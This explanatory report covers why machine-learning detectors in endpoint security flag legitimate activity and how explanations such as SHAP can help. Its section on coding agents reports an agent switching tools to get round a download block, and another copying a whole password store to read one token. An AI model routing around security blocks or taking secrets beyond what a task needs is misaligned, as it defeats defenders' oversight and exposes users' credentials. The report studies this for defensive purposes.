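# Explainable machine learning in endpoint detection and response: why models raise false positives and how explanations can reduce them

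## What does an endpoint detector do, and what counts as a false positive?

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that runs on an organisation's laptops and servers, records what happens on them, raises alerts when the activity looks like an attack, and lets defenders intervene remotely. White House memorandum M-22-01 (2021) described EDR as continuous monitoring and collection of endpoint data combined with "rules-based automated response and analysis capabilities". EDR products now also use machine-learning models, which turn a file or a stretch of activity into a number, but the person who must act on that number can learn very little from it alone.

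Explainable machine learning is a set of methods for showing why a model produced a particular score. It is appealing in EDR because many alerts are false positives, triggered by people doing their jobs. Someone has to read these alerts, and an explanation might make that faster or show how to prevent similar ones.

### From the sensor to the analyst

Windows includes a certificate tool, certutil, that can encode a file as base64, which represents any data as plain text characters. An administrator might do this to move a certificate through a system that accepts only text, while an attacker might run the same command to disguise stolen data before sending it out.

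The EDR sensor, a program on the machine, records the start of the process and its command line. Such records are called telemetry. In Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's EDR product, they cover processes, network activity, logins, and changes to files and to the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. The sensor limits how often it records identical events that repeat rapidly, and Microsoft warns customers not to treat the product as an audit log. Analysts and models therefore work from an incomplete record of what happened.

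The sensor sends its telemetry to a central service, where detectors check the event. One of them could be a rule that *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) reprints from a public collection written in Sigma, an open format for detection rules. The rule fires when the command line contains the encode option and either the program's file name ends in certutil.exe or its original name is CertUtil.exe. Like every rule of its kind in that collection, it examines each record on its own. Its writers graded it "medium" and noted in the rule that legitimate use "will trigger some false positives".

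A match raises an alert, which the product may group with related alerts into an incident. The alert or incident then joins a queue in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews alerts and investigates attacks. Most large SOCs work in tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three. First-tier analysts do the triage, a first review that closes an alert or passes it on. Second-tier analysts investigate what remains, and a third tier hunts for attacks that raised no alert. For the certutil alert, triage means finding out who ran the command, on which file, and what the machine did next.

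If the answers suggest an attack, the team responds. Microsoft's *Overview of endpoint detection and response* lists the manual actions available in the company's smaller plans: scan the machine, isolate it from the network, stop and quarantine a file, or block the file everywhere. Microsoft also describes automated investigations that give each piece of evidence a verdict of "malicious", "suspicious" or "no threats found", then either act or wait for approval, depending on the customer's settings. A false positive can therefore remove a file that someone needs, as well as waste an analyst's time. Administrators can undo most automatic actions, but not actions that an analyst takes through a live session on the machine.

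### Rules, file models and behaviour models

Anyone who reads a hand-written rule, such as the certutil rule, can see exactly why it fired. But the rule can never find anything its writers did not think of.

A static model scores a file without running it. Developers train it on large collections of malicious and harmless programs, and it learns which byte patterns or header fields are typical of each. It can recognise a malicious program that no rule describes. It can't help with certutil, because the file is a genuine part of Windows and the question is whether someone is misusing it.

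Behavioural models score activity. Some learn from examples of attacks, while others learn what is normal for each user or machine and flag departures from it. The second approach can catch a stolen account or an unknown type of attack, but it also flags ordinary changes, such as a new administrator or a software launch.

Commercial products combine all of these. Microsoft describes a cloud service that applies signatures (patterns of known attacks), behavioural analytics and artificial intelligence to the same telemetry. How a vendor weighs the parts against each other is usually a trade secret, but Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built such a combination in the open and tested it in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. There, a detector's output is only a signal. A second stage adds up the signals about the same person,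 device or service into a risk *r*, and each new signal of weight *w* moves the risk to

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

In Canale's system, a first signal of weight 0.5 puts the risk at 0.5. A second signal of weight 0.4 raises it to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, the level that triggers an alert. The more often a rule fires, the less weight it has, so a rule that fires all day adds little to the risk. Changing this discount from mild to stronger cut false positives from 290 a day to 30, and the system still found 62% of the attacks. Canale calls the simulator's positive results best cases, because the simulator logs every layer of the company and links every identity. On a real authentication log from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the pipelines found the staged attacks only once within a limit of ten false positives a day.

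### Error rates and the base rate

Most detectors produce a score, and an operator or vendor sets a threshold above which the score becomes an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and flags more legitimate activity. Three measures describe the outcome:

- Recall is the share of attacks that the detector finds.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks.

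Confusing the false-positive rate with precision is the most common mistake in reading claims about detectors. Suppose a detector scores 1,000,000 items a day, of which 20 are malicious, with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It finds 19 of the 20 malicious items, but it also flags 0.1% of the 999,980 benign ones, or about 1,000. Only 19 of the roughly 1,019 alerts are real, so precision is 1.9% despite the low false-positive rate. At five minutes an alert, reviewing the false ones would take more than 80 hours a day.

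| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 19 | 16% |
| 0.0019% | 19 | 19 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 19 | 66% |

For half of all alerts to be real, the false-positive rate has to fall about fiftyfold, to near 0.0019%. Better recall hardly helps, because even a detector that found all 20 malicious items would reach a precision of only 2.0% at the original false-positive rate.

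The argument comes from Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. If π is the share of items that are malicious (the base rate), *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then Bayes' theorem gives

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

When π is tiny, 1 − π is nearly 1, and the result depends mostly on *F*. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions that each touched ten records, which gives the same base rate of 20 in a million. Even if a detector caught every intrusion record, it needed a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 to reach a precision of 66%. With a recall of 70%, precision at that rate was 58%. Axelsson did not expect faster computers to help, because they produce more log records and intrusions do not increase at the same rate.

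The argument is weaker on how operators respond to false alarms. Axelsson assumed that they stop trusting a system when about half its alarms are false, but the evidence came from power stations, paper mills and ships, and no one had tested this in computer security. A false-positive rate also means little unless the reader knows whether it counts records, files, processes or machines. Axelsson grouped the million records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 gives 100 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

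Canale avoids this by setting a fixed workload first and then counting the attacks each pipeline finds within it. The simulated company's signatures found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day. When limited to 100 false positives a day, they found 1%.

Practitioners often use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that prove false, which is one minus precision. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) cites a SOC that cut its false-positive rate from 78% to 48%. Those figures are almost certainly shares of alerts, because by the definition above, 78% would mean alerts on more than three quarters of all legitimate activity on the network. Ndichu and colleagues formally define the rate over existing alerts and use the analyst's label, so their rate measures how often an analyst mistakes a benign alert for an attack. A single detector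 could have a rate of 0.1% by the definition above and 98% as a share of alerts, while the rate Ndichu and colleagues define would vary with the analyst.

### What counts as false

All these measures assume that someone can tell which alerts are false. Suppose the person who ran certutil was an administrator moving a certificate. The alert was useless, even though the rule matched exactly what its writers intended.

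Microsoft defines a false positive as a file, process or other entity that the product identified as malicious although it "isn't actually a threat", which could cover the administrator's command. On the same page, however, Microsoft tells analysts to classify an accurate but unimportant alert as a true positive and then suppress it. The product's menu also offers "Informational, expected activity", which Microsoft elsewhere reserves for alerts that are technically accurate but reflect normal behaviour or a simulated attack. Two careful analysts could therefore classify the certutil alert differently, and any statistics the SOC draws from those labels would depend on their choices.

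Some alerts are clearly false positives. ITPro's *Microsoft Defender drops "downpour" of false ransomware alerts on customers* describes two hours in which a faulty update made Defender for Endpoint report ransomware behaviour by OfficeSvcMgr.exe, an Office program, when there was none.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) centred their study, *99% False Positives*, on the distinction between the two situations. They surveyed 20 practitioners online and then interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs, most of them in Britain, whom they reached through professional contacts. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives. The interviews showed that the term can include alarms that correctly detect what they were designed to detect. An incident responder said that most alarms are "benign triggers", where the condition matches perfectly but the circumstances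 are legitimate. Another interviewee described a signature that repeatedly and correctly flags vulnerable versions of Java in companies that know about them and have accepted the risk.

The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The analyst added that the team still had to look at them. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded from the interviews that most of that 99% were benign triggers, but neither claim is based on a count of alerts. Survey respondents who gave numbers differed widely: one found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts, another in 50 of every 200. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran still repeat the figure, writing that analysts describe false-positive rates approaching 99%. Only two of the survey's respondents used tools based on machine learning, so the study is mainly evidence about signatures and correlation rules.

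One of its examples also shows that the boundary between a benign trigger and a false positive is unclear. A furniture seller's orders kept setting off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database, because the signature matched the words "drop table" and the company sold a drop table. The alarm was a benign trigger if the signature was meant to detect those words, but a false positive if it was meant to detect database attacks.

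A count did follow. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, obtained 115.6 million network alerts from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering 2018 to 2022, together with forensic reports on the centre's known compromises. They sorted the 14.4 million alerts of the later period, December 2020 to July 2022, by cause:

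| Cause | Share | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 48.91% | 7.06 million |
| Failed attack attempts | 27.37% | 3.95 million |
| Unknown | 23.72% | 3.42 million |
| Successful attacks | 0.01% | 1,114 |

To identify the attempts, they removed the benign cases and then relied on a router that automatically blocks addresses matching high-confidence attack patterns. For the benign triggers, they reviewed the alert categories with two of the SOC's analysts and counted only those with clear evidence of a legitimate cause, so 48.91% is a lower bound. The biggest groups were penetration tests the centre had commissioned (2.7 million alerts), failures of the logging system (2.6 million) and outside domain names hosted on the centre's own addresses (1.4 million). Counting the logging failures as benign triggers stretches the term, since those alerts never reported an attack.

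Yang and colleagues define false positives separately, as benign activity that the detector wrongly judged to be an attack, but their count has no row for them. Any such alerts must be among the quarter classed as unknown. The share of false positives in the same log therefore varies widely with the definition. If a false positive is any alert not linked to a known successful attack, the share is 99.99%. If it is any alert on activity that was not an attack, the share is between 49% and 73%, depending on what the unknown alerts were. If it is only a mistake by the detector, the share is at most 24%.

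The 0.01% figure is a share of alerts, measured after detection, so it is closer to precision than to a base rate, though Ndichu and colleagues cite it as a modern case of Axelsson's skewed base rate. It also rests on only three attacks, and a single break-in to a database server produced 1,101 of their 1,114 alerts. Of those, 1,069 concerned login attempts that the intruder made from the server over HTTP, the web's protocol. If the intruder had made only a few such attempts, the share would have been far smaller, even with the same detector and number of attacks. Yang and colleagues caution that findings from one research centre's network alerts may not apply to EDR, and no comparable public count of EDR alerts appears alongside theirs.

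Not every SOC regards false positives as a serious problem. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 18 analysts and managers from six industries, fifteen of whom said false positives were not a major issue. The paper's introduction says that none of the interviewees considered them one, but its table shows that 12.5% of the analysts and 20% of the managers named a high false-positive rate as an issue. Those percentages fit one of eight analysts and two of ten managers, which leaves the fifteen. These teams did get false positives, but they corrected them one by one as they appeared. One manager said it was possible to remove every false positive, but that doing so would mean missing some real attacks.

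Alahmadi and colleagues found this result puzzling and used their distinction to explain it, reasoning that analysts who do not blame the tool for benign triggers will report few false positives. That may be right, but nobody asked the same people both questions. The samples also differ: about half of Alahmadi's interviewees worked for outsourced SOCs, compared with only five of Kokulu's eighteen. Outsourced SOCs watch other companies' networks with less knowledge of what is normal there, and some interviewees said they raise doubtful alarms to be on the safe side. False positives could also be frequent without being the problem a team most wants fixed.

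Newer studies still use "false positive" in different ways. *ADR* (2026) reports on a deployed detector for AI agent sessions. Analysts labelled 34% of its alerts true positives, 17% true but non-malicious and 49% false positives. The paper warns that many in the last group were deliberate escalations of complicated but harmless sessions. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) labels every alert benign if it matches no known attack event. Of the 1,247 alerts in its test set, 433 only record a successful login to a mail server. A system can reduce its measured false positives by learning to dismiss these logins, even if it cannot judge harder cases.

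The broad sense is the useful one for measuring workload, so in this report "false positive" on its own means any alert on activity that is not an attack. This includes benign triggers, but they need a different remedy from the detector's mistakes. Mistakes call for a better detector, whereas benign triggers call for knowledge of the organisation, such as which administrators handle certificates.

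### Kinds of explanation

When a rule raises an alert, an analyst can check which of the two has happened because the rule's condition is explicit. If a behavioural model gives the administrator's session a score of 0.93, the analyst has nothing to compare with the facts without an explanation of what drove the score.

A local explanation covers one verdict, for instance that this session scored high mainly because of the encode option and the late hour. A global explanation describes the whole model, for instance that command lines generally count for more than file properties. Some models, such as a short decision tree or the certutil rule, are simple enough to read, so their explanations are built in. For a model that nobody can read directly, a separate method computes the explanation afterwards (a post-hoc explanation). It may give each input a share of the score (feature attribution)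 or look for a small change to the input that would have reversed the verdict (a counterfactual explanation). A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model, and even a correct one may not help an analyst make better decisions. An explanation that helps the analyst close an alert quickly won't prevent the next one unless someone changes the detector, and that change can make it miss attacks.

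## Why do models flag legitimate activity?

The right fix for a false positive depends on its cause. Research papers and vendors' reports point to seven causes: legitimate work that resembles an attack, novelty, shortcuts in the training data, laboratory data that differs from data on the machines in use, wrong labels, drift, and thresholds set on old data. The first two can mislead even a well-trained model, while the other five come from how people train, test and maintain it. A single false positive can have several causes.

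### Behaviour that attackers and legitimate users share

If an administrator and an attacker run the same certutil command, the sensor records identical events. A model whose only input is that event has to give both the same score.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, put this argument formally. They wanted to tell AI agents from ordinary programs on company laptops, but their reasoning applies to any two activities. They divide what a sensor can observe about a program *p* into its behaviour β(*p*), such as its process tree and the timing of its connections, and its identities ι(*p*), such as the names of the software and of the remote service. Two programs *a* and *b* are "behavioural twins" if

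β(*a*) = β(*b*) and ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*).

If two activities, *a* and *b*, behave identically, any detector that depends only on behaviour gives both the same result. If *a* is something the detector should catch and *b* is harmless, the detector will either miss *a* or falsely flag *b*, no matter how much training data it has.

Canale and Soulis tested the idea on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads, each run five times. One of their two behavioural rules looked for a script interpreter that held an encrypted outbound connection and had started a command shell. The other looked for the same behaviour in any program. Both rules flagged every twin, while a detector that also checked which service the program was talking to flagged none. Because they deliberately built the twins, the test can't measure how common twins are on real machines. They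 also accept that finer features, such as the timing of network traffic, might separate programs that are only nearly alike.

Knowing which program and account were used does not always distinguish legitimate activity from an attack either. In the certutil case, the attacker and the legitimate user run the same program, and they may use the same account if the attacker has stolen it. The remaining difference is whether anyone authorised the work, which endpoint telemetry rarely contains. *ADR* describes the same gap for AI agents, where an EDR product records that an agent wrote a file but not the user's request that led to it.

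In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on activity that an antivirus vendor had recorded on customers' Windows machines in 2018. One model gave regular patches for Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, an average malware score of 37%, almost 2.5 times the average for harmless activity. Kaya and colleagues think the patches are hard to classify because they make sensitive changes to the machine.

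### Coding agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are a growing source of legitimate activity that resembles an intrusion. They run commands under the user's own account, and to finish a task they may open shells, read stored credentials and download packages, as intruders do after breaking in.

In *When AI agents look like attackers*, the security vendor Sophos examined a week of Windows telemetry from June 2026. It counted the machines on which activity started by AI agents triggered blocking rules. Rules against credential theft made up 56.2% of the hits, and rules against suspicious execution made up 28.8%. The most common credential rule fires when a process decrypts credentials saved in a browser. In one case, an add-on for Claude Code did this through PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, while automating a browser. Sophos judged that the activity was almost certainly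 benign but that the rule was right to fire.

In another case, Codex tried to download the Python installer with certutil, which can fetch files as well as encode them, and a rule blocked it. Codex tried several variations over about ten minutes, then switched to bitsadmin, another Windows program that can download files, and a second rule blocked that. The installer came from python.org, so the download was legitimate. But human intruders also try another tool after a block, and defenders used to treat this behavior as a sign of a human intruder.

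Sophos counted hits from hand-written rules, not model scores, and did not publish the total number of machines. Its percentages describe the mix of hits among agents that triggered a rule, not how often agents trigger one.

Intezer, a company that sells automated alert triage, has published a larger count. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from customers' SOCs and found about 73,000 related to AI, or 0.43%. The monthly number rose by 685% between February and June 2026, to almost eight times its starting level. Intezer sorted the alerts into three classes:

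| Class | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: legitimate activity that set off a detection older than AI agents | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Security risk: a real exposure, but no compromise | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | 0.02% | 15 |

Some of the false alerts were labelled as serious threats. At several customers, the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop application triggered the alert "Ransomware Operations detected". At one customer, a single detection produced 55% of all critical alerts. It flagged Expand.exe, a Windows program for unpacking files, while a developer's coding agent was setting up a shell environment.

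Intezer labelled the alerts itself and has a commercial interest in showing that SOCs receive many alerts they don't need to read. Fishbein describes no outside check of the labels. The 73,000 alerts also include some that aren't about coding agents, such as alerts about employees giving AI applications access to their accounts and phishing emails that misuse the names of AI companies. No confirmed attack came from a customer's own agent. The 685% growth figure is uncertain too, because the report applies it once to the share of alerts and once to their number, and Intezer was adding customers during the period.

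These alerts are also hard to judge. Intezer's platform originally labelled 79.8% of them benign, but the company later classed 94.1% as noise. At least 14.3%, or more than 10,000 alerts, must therefore have been labelled "suspicious" or "malicious" before Intezer classed them as noise.

A SOC should not ignore everything an agent does, either. Most alerts in the security-risk class come from developers running agents with permission prompts switched off. That work is legitimate, so the alerts are false positives in the broad sense, but Fishbein thinks they deserve the most attention. In one case, an agent copied every secret in a Mac's password store to a temporary file to read a single token.

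CrowdStrike, another security vendor, reports the same trend but describes it inconsistently. In one announcement of its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), CrowdStrike says that detection leads triggered by agents grew at 2.5 times the rate of those triggered by people. In another, it says that agents produce 2.5 times as many leads as people do.

### Novelty mistaken for malice

A model that learns what is normal flags anything new, and in a large company much new activity is harmless. If 10,000 people each log in to one unfamiliar machine a week, there are about 2,000 first-time logins every working day.

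The models that Canale trained on each user's normal behaviour raised about 32,000 false positives a day on the Los Alamos authentication log and found 37% of the 169 staged attack cases. The staged logins looked like the many legitimate logins by users to machines they had not used before.

New programs cause similar trouble. Some of the blocks in Sophos's telemetry came from a protection that stopped agents from running executables with a low reputation, meaning that Sophos had little evidence that they were safe. A program that a developer has just compiled has no reputation. None of the blocked executables that Sophos examined appeared malicious.

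Giving novelty less weight reduces these alerts, but it can also hide attacks. Canale's discount for frequent signals had this effect. The system found 70% of the attacks that used a new malicious program when employees in the simulated company installed no new harmless programs, but only 5% when they installed 300 a day. False positives stayed near 38 a day throughout, so an operator watching only that number would not have noticed the drop in detection.

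### Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a feature that separates malicious from harmless examples in the training data but has nothing to do with malice. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) calls this a spurious correlation and lists it among ten common pitfalls. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends the list to anyone designing an experiment. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found clear spurious correlations in a fifth of them. They could not tell whether some of the other papers had the same problem, because those papers did not try to explain their models' decisions.

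Arp and colleagues also showed how a shortcut arises. Researchers collecting Android apps can easily end up with harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app markets. Arp and colleagues trained classifiers on such a mix, using the features of two published detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS, and then repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google Play. Recall fell from 96% to 85% with DREBIN's features, and precision fell from 82% to 71% with OPSEQS's. In the original mix, the address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. The classifier had partly learned which market an app came from, so a harmless app from another market would lack that evidence in its favour.

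Kaya and colleagues found a similar pattern in traces, which are records of running programs. Researchers usually collect traces in a sandbox, an isolated machine where they can run malware safely. In one commercial sandbox, a file name connected with Spotify appeared in the traces of 3% of the training samples, all of them malware. On customers' machines, it appeared in the traces of 0.2% of samples, none of them malware. A file name connected with Python showed the same pattern. The sandbox's operators had probably installed particular applications on it. A model trained on the sandbox traces could learn to raise the score of any program that touches Spotify's files, but the counts don't measure how many false alarms this caused.

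File models can learn shortcuts that are much harder to notice. Canale trained two kinds of model on 184,103 Windows programs, with malware from a public collection and harmless files from open-source software. One model, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. The other combines many small decision trees and reads structural features, such as the fields in a file's header. Canale kept 3,634 harmless files out of the training data. All of them were built with the same compiler toolchain, Microsoft's MSVC, which is a set of tools for turning source code into programs. They included parts of Python, .NET and PowerShell.

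| Harmless files in the test | MalConv, AUC | Structural model, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar toolchains | 0.99999 | 0.99999 |
| From the held-out toolchain | 0.958 | 0.9996 |

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the area under a plot of recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every malicious file scores higher than every harmless one.

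MalConv had an AUC of 0.958 on the held-out files, but it scored 18% of the harmless ones above 0.999. To keep the false-positive rate on them at 1% or less, an operator would have had to set the threshold so high that MalConv caught no malware. AUC can still be high in such a case because it averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. The range below 1%, the only part a SOC can tolerate, contributes at most 0.01 to the total.

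At a threshold of 0.5, MalConv flagged 0.09% of harmless files from familiar toolchains and 29.9% of those from the held-out toolchain. Canale also fed file scores into the simulated company, where employees ran 3,000 new harmless programs each working day. The scores alone produced about five false positives a day when the programs came from familiar toolchains and 539 when they came from an unseen one.

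Canale concludes that MalConv had learned to recognise toolchains as much as malware. A version that read whole files instead of the first two megabytes did no better, so the missing bytes were not the problem. However, the conclusion rests on one held-out group, and many of its files belong to the same few products, so they share more than a compiler. Structural features can also mislead a model. In a collection of macOS programs, 65% of the older malware combined versions for two kinds of processor in one file, and none of the harmless programs did. A model that read only file headers reached an AUC of 0.999 in validation but only 0.54 on the newest malware, most of which lacked that format.

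AUC also depends on which harmless programs are in the test. The model that Kaya and colleagues trained on endpoint data had an AUC of 0.875 overall, but only 0.626 when the only harmless programs in the test were Defender patches.

### Laboratory data unlike the machines in use

Most published behavioural detectors learn from sandbox traces and then face more sandbox traces in the test. Kaya and colleagues instead tested three published designs on about a million traces from real machines in more than 100 countries. The figures are for the best design, at a false-positive rate of 1%:

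| Training data | Test data | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Real machines | about 17% |
| Real machines | Real machines | about 49% |

Because the comparison fixes the false-positive rate, the drop in performance appears as missed malware. An operator who lowered the threshold to recover the lost recall would get more false positives instead. Performance in real use could also be worse than the table shows, because Kaya and colleagues used the test data to help choose both the thresholds and the best models, while an operator has to choose them in advance.

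Harmless programs on real machines also produced traces that differed from the model's sandbox training data. The researchers added a filter that rejects traces unlike the training data and set it to reject 10% of sandbox traces. It rejected 39% of the harmless traces from real machines.

One reason is that a sandbox has no real user. The Roblox game launcher can download updates or start a game, depending on what the player clicks. Neither of the two sandboxes in the study ever started a game, so that behaviour would be new to a model trained on their traces when it appeared on a customer's machine. Other differences between sandboxes and real use come from the machines themselves. Traces of programs from the browser maker Opera were nearly identical within each sandbox but varied widely between real machines.

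A second reason is that behavioural models get the difficult cases, because blocklists, signatures and file models decide the obvious ones first. When Kaya and colleagues matched the mix of malware families in their sandbox test to the mix on real machines, recall fell from 93% to 63%. The harmless programs on real machines were also harder to classify. Nearly 8% of them were Defender patches, while the sandbox test contained only two such patches.

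The data is from 2018, covers one vendor's customers and contains no network activity, so the exact percentages may not hold for current products. But a laboratory test that leaves out these programs will still underestimate false positives.

### Wrong labels

A model also learns the errors in its training labels. Researchers often label programs with VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with many antivirus engines, and call a file malware if enough engines detect it. If enough engines mistakenly detect the same legitimate file, the model learns to classify it as malware.

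That happened with Roblox in the study by Kaya and colleagues, who labelled a program as malware when more than five engines detected it. Six of the 19 Roblox programs in the training data met that threshold. None of the 29 in the test data did, but the model still gave them an average malware score of 40%, higher than it gave the Defender patches.

One remedy is to train on the number of engines that detect a file instead of a yes-or-no label. Kaya and colleagues divided that number by 20, raised the result to the power 0.75, and capped it at 1. A file that six engines detect then counts as 0.41 malicious instead of fully malicious. At the same false-positive rate, this raised recall from 49.5% to 50.6% for the best design and from 43.5% to 49.2% for a more complex one.

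Only about 500 of the roughly 17,000 endpoint training samples were malware, and old and recent labels disagreed for about as many samples. Kaya and colleagues consider the overall effect of wrong labels minimal because the labels agreed for 97% of the samples, but that percentage doesn't account for how few samples were malware.

A SOC can create the same problem with its own labels. If analysts follow Microsoft's advice and classify an accurate but unimportant alert as a true positive, a model trained on those labels will learn to classify the administrator's certutil command as an attack.

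### Drift and old thresholds

Even with good data and correct labels, a model learns from the past, while software, users and attacks keep changing. In Canale's simulation, a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday together raised false positives from 30 to 35 a day. More than five years ago, Sophos wrote a rule against PowerShell commands disguised by a particular way of formatting text. The rule stayed accurate for years, but coding agents now write harmless commands with similar formatting.

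Drift can do its damage through the threshold alone. Canale trained a model on three months of BODMAS, a collection of dated Windows programs, and set the threshold so that 0.1% of harmless files would exceed it. Canale then tested the model on the following eleven months, once unchanged and once with monthly retraining. The results for six of those months were:

| Month | AUC, unchanged model | False-positive rate, unchanged | False-positive rate, retrained monthly |
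|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.9993 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| January 2020 | 0.9995 | 0.35% | 0.34% |
| February 2020 | 0.9986 | 0.62% | 0.03% |
| May 2020 | 0.9998 | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| July 2020 | 0.9995 | 0.06% | 0.19% |
| September 2020 | 0.9997 | 0.10% | 0.12% |

In February, the unchanged model flagged six times as many harmless files as intended. For the detector that processes a million items a day, that would mean about 6,200 false alerts instead of 1,000. AUC was slightly higher in January than in November, although the false-positive rate was seven times as high.

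A model's false-positive rate can rise while its AUC stays the same, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the false-positive rate depends on how many harmless files score above a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and every malicious file scores at least 0.99. In one month, one harmless file in 1,000 scores above the threshold, at 0.93. In a later month, six in 1,000 do, with scores between 0.91 and 0.97. The false-positive rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.6%, but AUC is exactly 1 in both months because every malicious file still scores higher than every harmless one.

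Retraining solved the problem in February but not in January, and in July the retrained model had a higher false-positive rate than the model that wasn't retrained. Retraining was still worthwhile because it improved recall, which in September was 99.5% with retraining and 96.2% without.

Canale advises monitoring how many alerts the threshold produces as well as AUC. An operator can count alerts without labels, and because attacks are so rare, the share of items flagged is close to the false-positive rate. A sudden rise could still be a real wave of attacks, so someone has to check a sample of the flagged items before raising the threshold.

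### What one explanation can reveal

An explanation of a single alert can show whether features of the flagged item caused the false positive, but not whether the cause was the training data, the alert threshold or changes since the model was trained.

| Cause | What one explanation can reveal | What takes many alerts or other data |
|---|---|---|
| Shared behaviour | Which actions raised the score, so that an analyst can check who authorised them | How often legitimate users do the same |
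| Novelty | That the score rests on a first occurrence | How common first occurrences are |
| Shortcut | A feature with no plausible link to malice, if it has a readable name | Whether the model relies on it generally |
| Laboratory data | Very little | Scores on real machines compared with scores in the laboratory |
| Wrong labels | At most, a resemblance to a known product | Repeated alerts on that product, and the labels of similar training files |
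| Drift | Very little | Scores and features over time |
| Old threshold | How far the score is above the threshold | The share of items flagged each week |

Shortcuts are the hardest cause of false positives to identify. Arp and colleagues recommend explanation methods for finding them, and an analyst who saw a Spotify file name at the top of an explanation would have good reason to suspect one. Explanations of a raw-byte model contain no such names. When Canale traced MalConv's scores for detected malware back to the bytes, 86% of the weight fell in the body of the file. An analyst could not tell from this result whether the model had recognised malicious code or a compiler. Only tests on 3,634 harmless files from an unfamiliar toolchain exposed the problem.

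Outdated thresholds are even harder to see in explanations. An analyst could have read an accurate, sensible explanation for every harmless file that the BODMAS model flagged in February 2020 without learning that six times too many files were crossing the threshold.

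## How can a score be traced to the features that raised it?

Suppose an administrator writes a script that installs an update on the company's laptops. The script is harmless, but a model gives it a score of 0.90, and every score above 0.80 raises an alert. In this invented example, the model uses three features. The script is unsigned (U), meaning that it has no digital signature to identify its publisher. It runs an encoded PowerShell command (E), and it is rare on the company's machines (R). The model would score the possible combinations as follows:

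| Features present | None | U | E | R | U, E | U, R | E, R | U, E, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

"None" is a signed, common script that runs a plain-text command.

The missing signature's contribution is hard to quantify because the effect of one feature depends on which others are present. Adding U to the ordinary script raises the score by 0.10, from 0.05 to 0.15, but adding it to a script that is already encoded and rare raises the score by 0.35, from 0.55 to 0.90.

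### Dividing the score with SHAP

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide a joint payoff among players whose contributions depend on each other. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used it as the basis for SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a general method for explaining models. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's score as the payoff.

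To calculate the values by hand, start with no features and add them one at a time. Credit each feature with the change it causes, repeat this for every possible order, and take the average:

| Order of adding | U | E | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, E, R | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| U, R, E | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| E, U, R | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| E, R, U | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| R, U, E | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
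| R, E, U | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.225** | **0.450** | **0.175** |

The formula gives the same result by grouping the orders. Let *n* be the number of features and *v*(*S*) the score when only the features in the set *S* are present. The SHAP value of feature *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the amount that *i* adds to the features in *S*. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. For the missing signature, this gives

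1/3 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.25 + 1/6 × 0.20 + 1/3 × 0.35 = 0.225.

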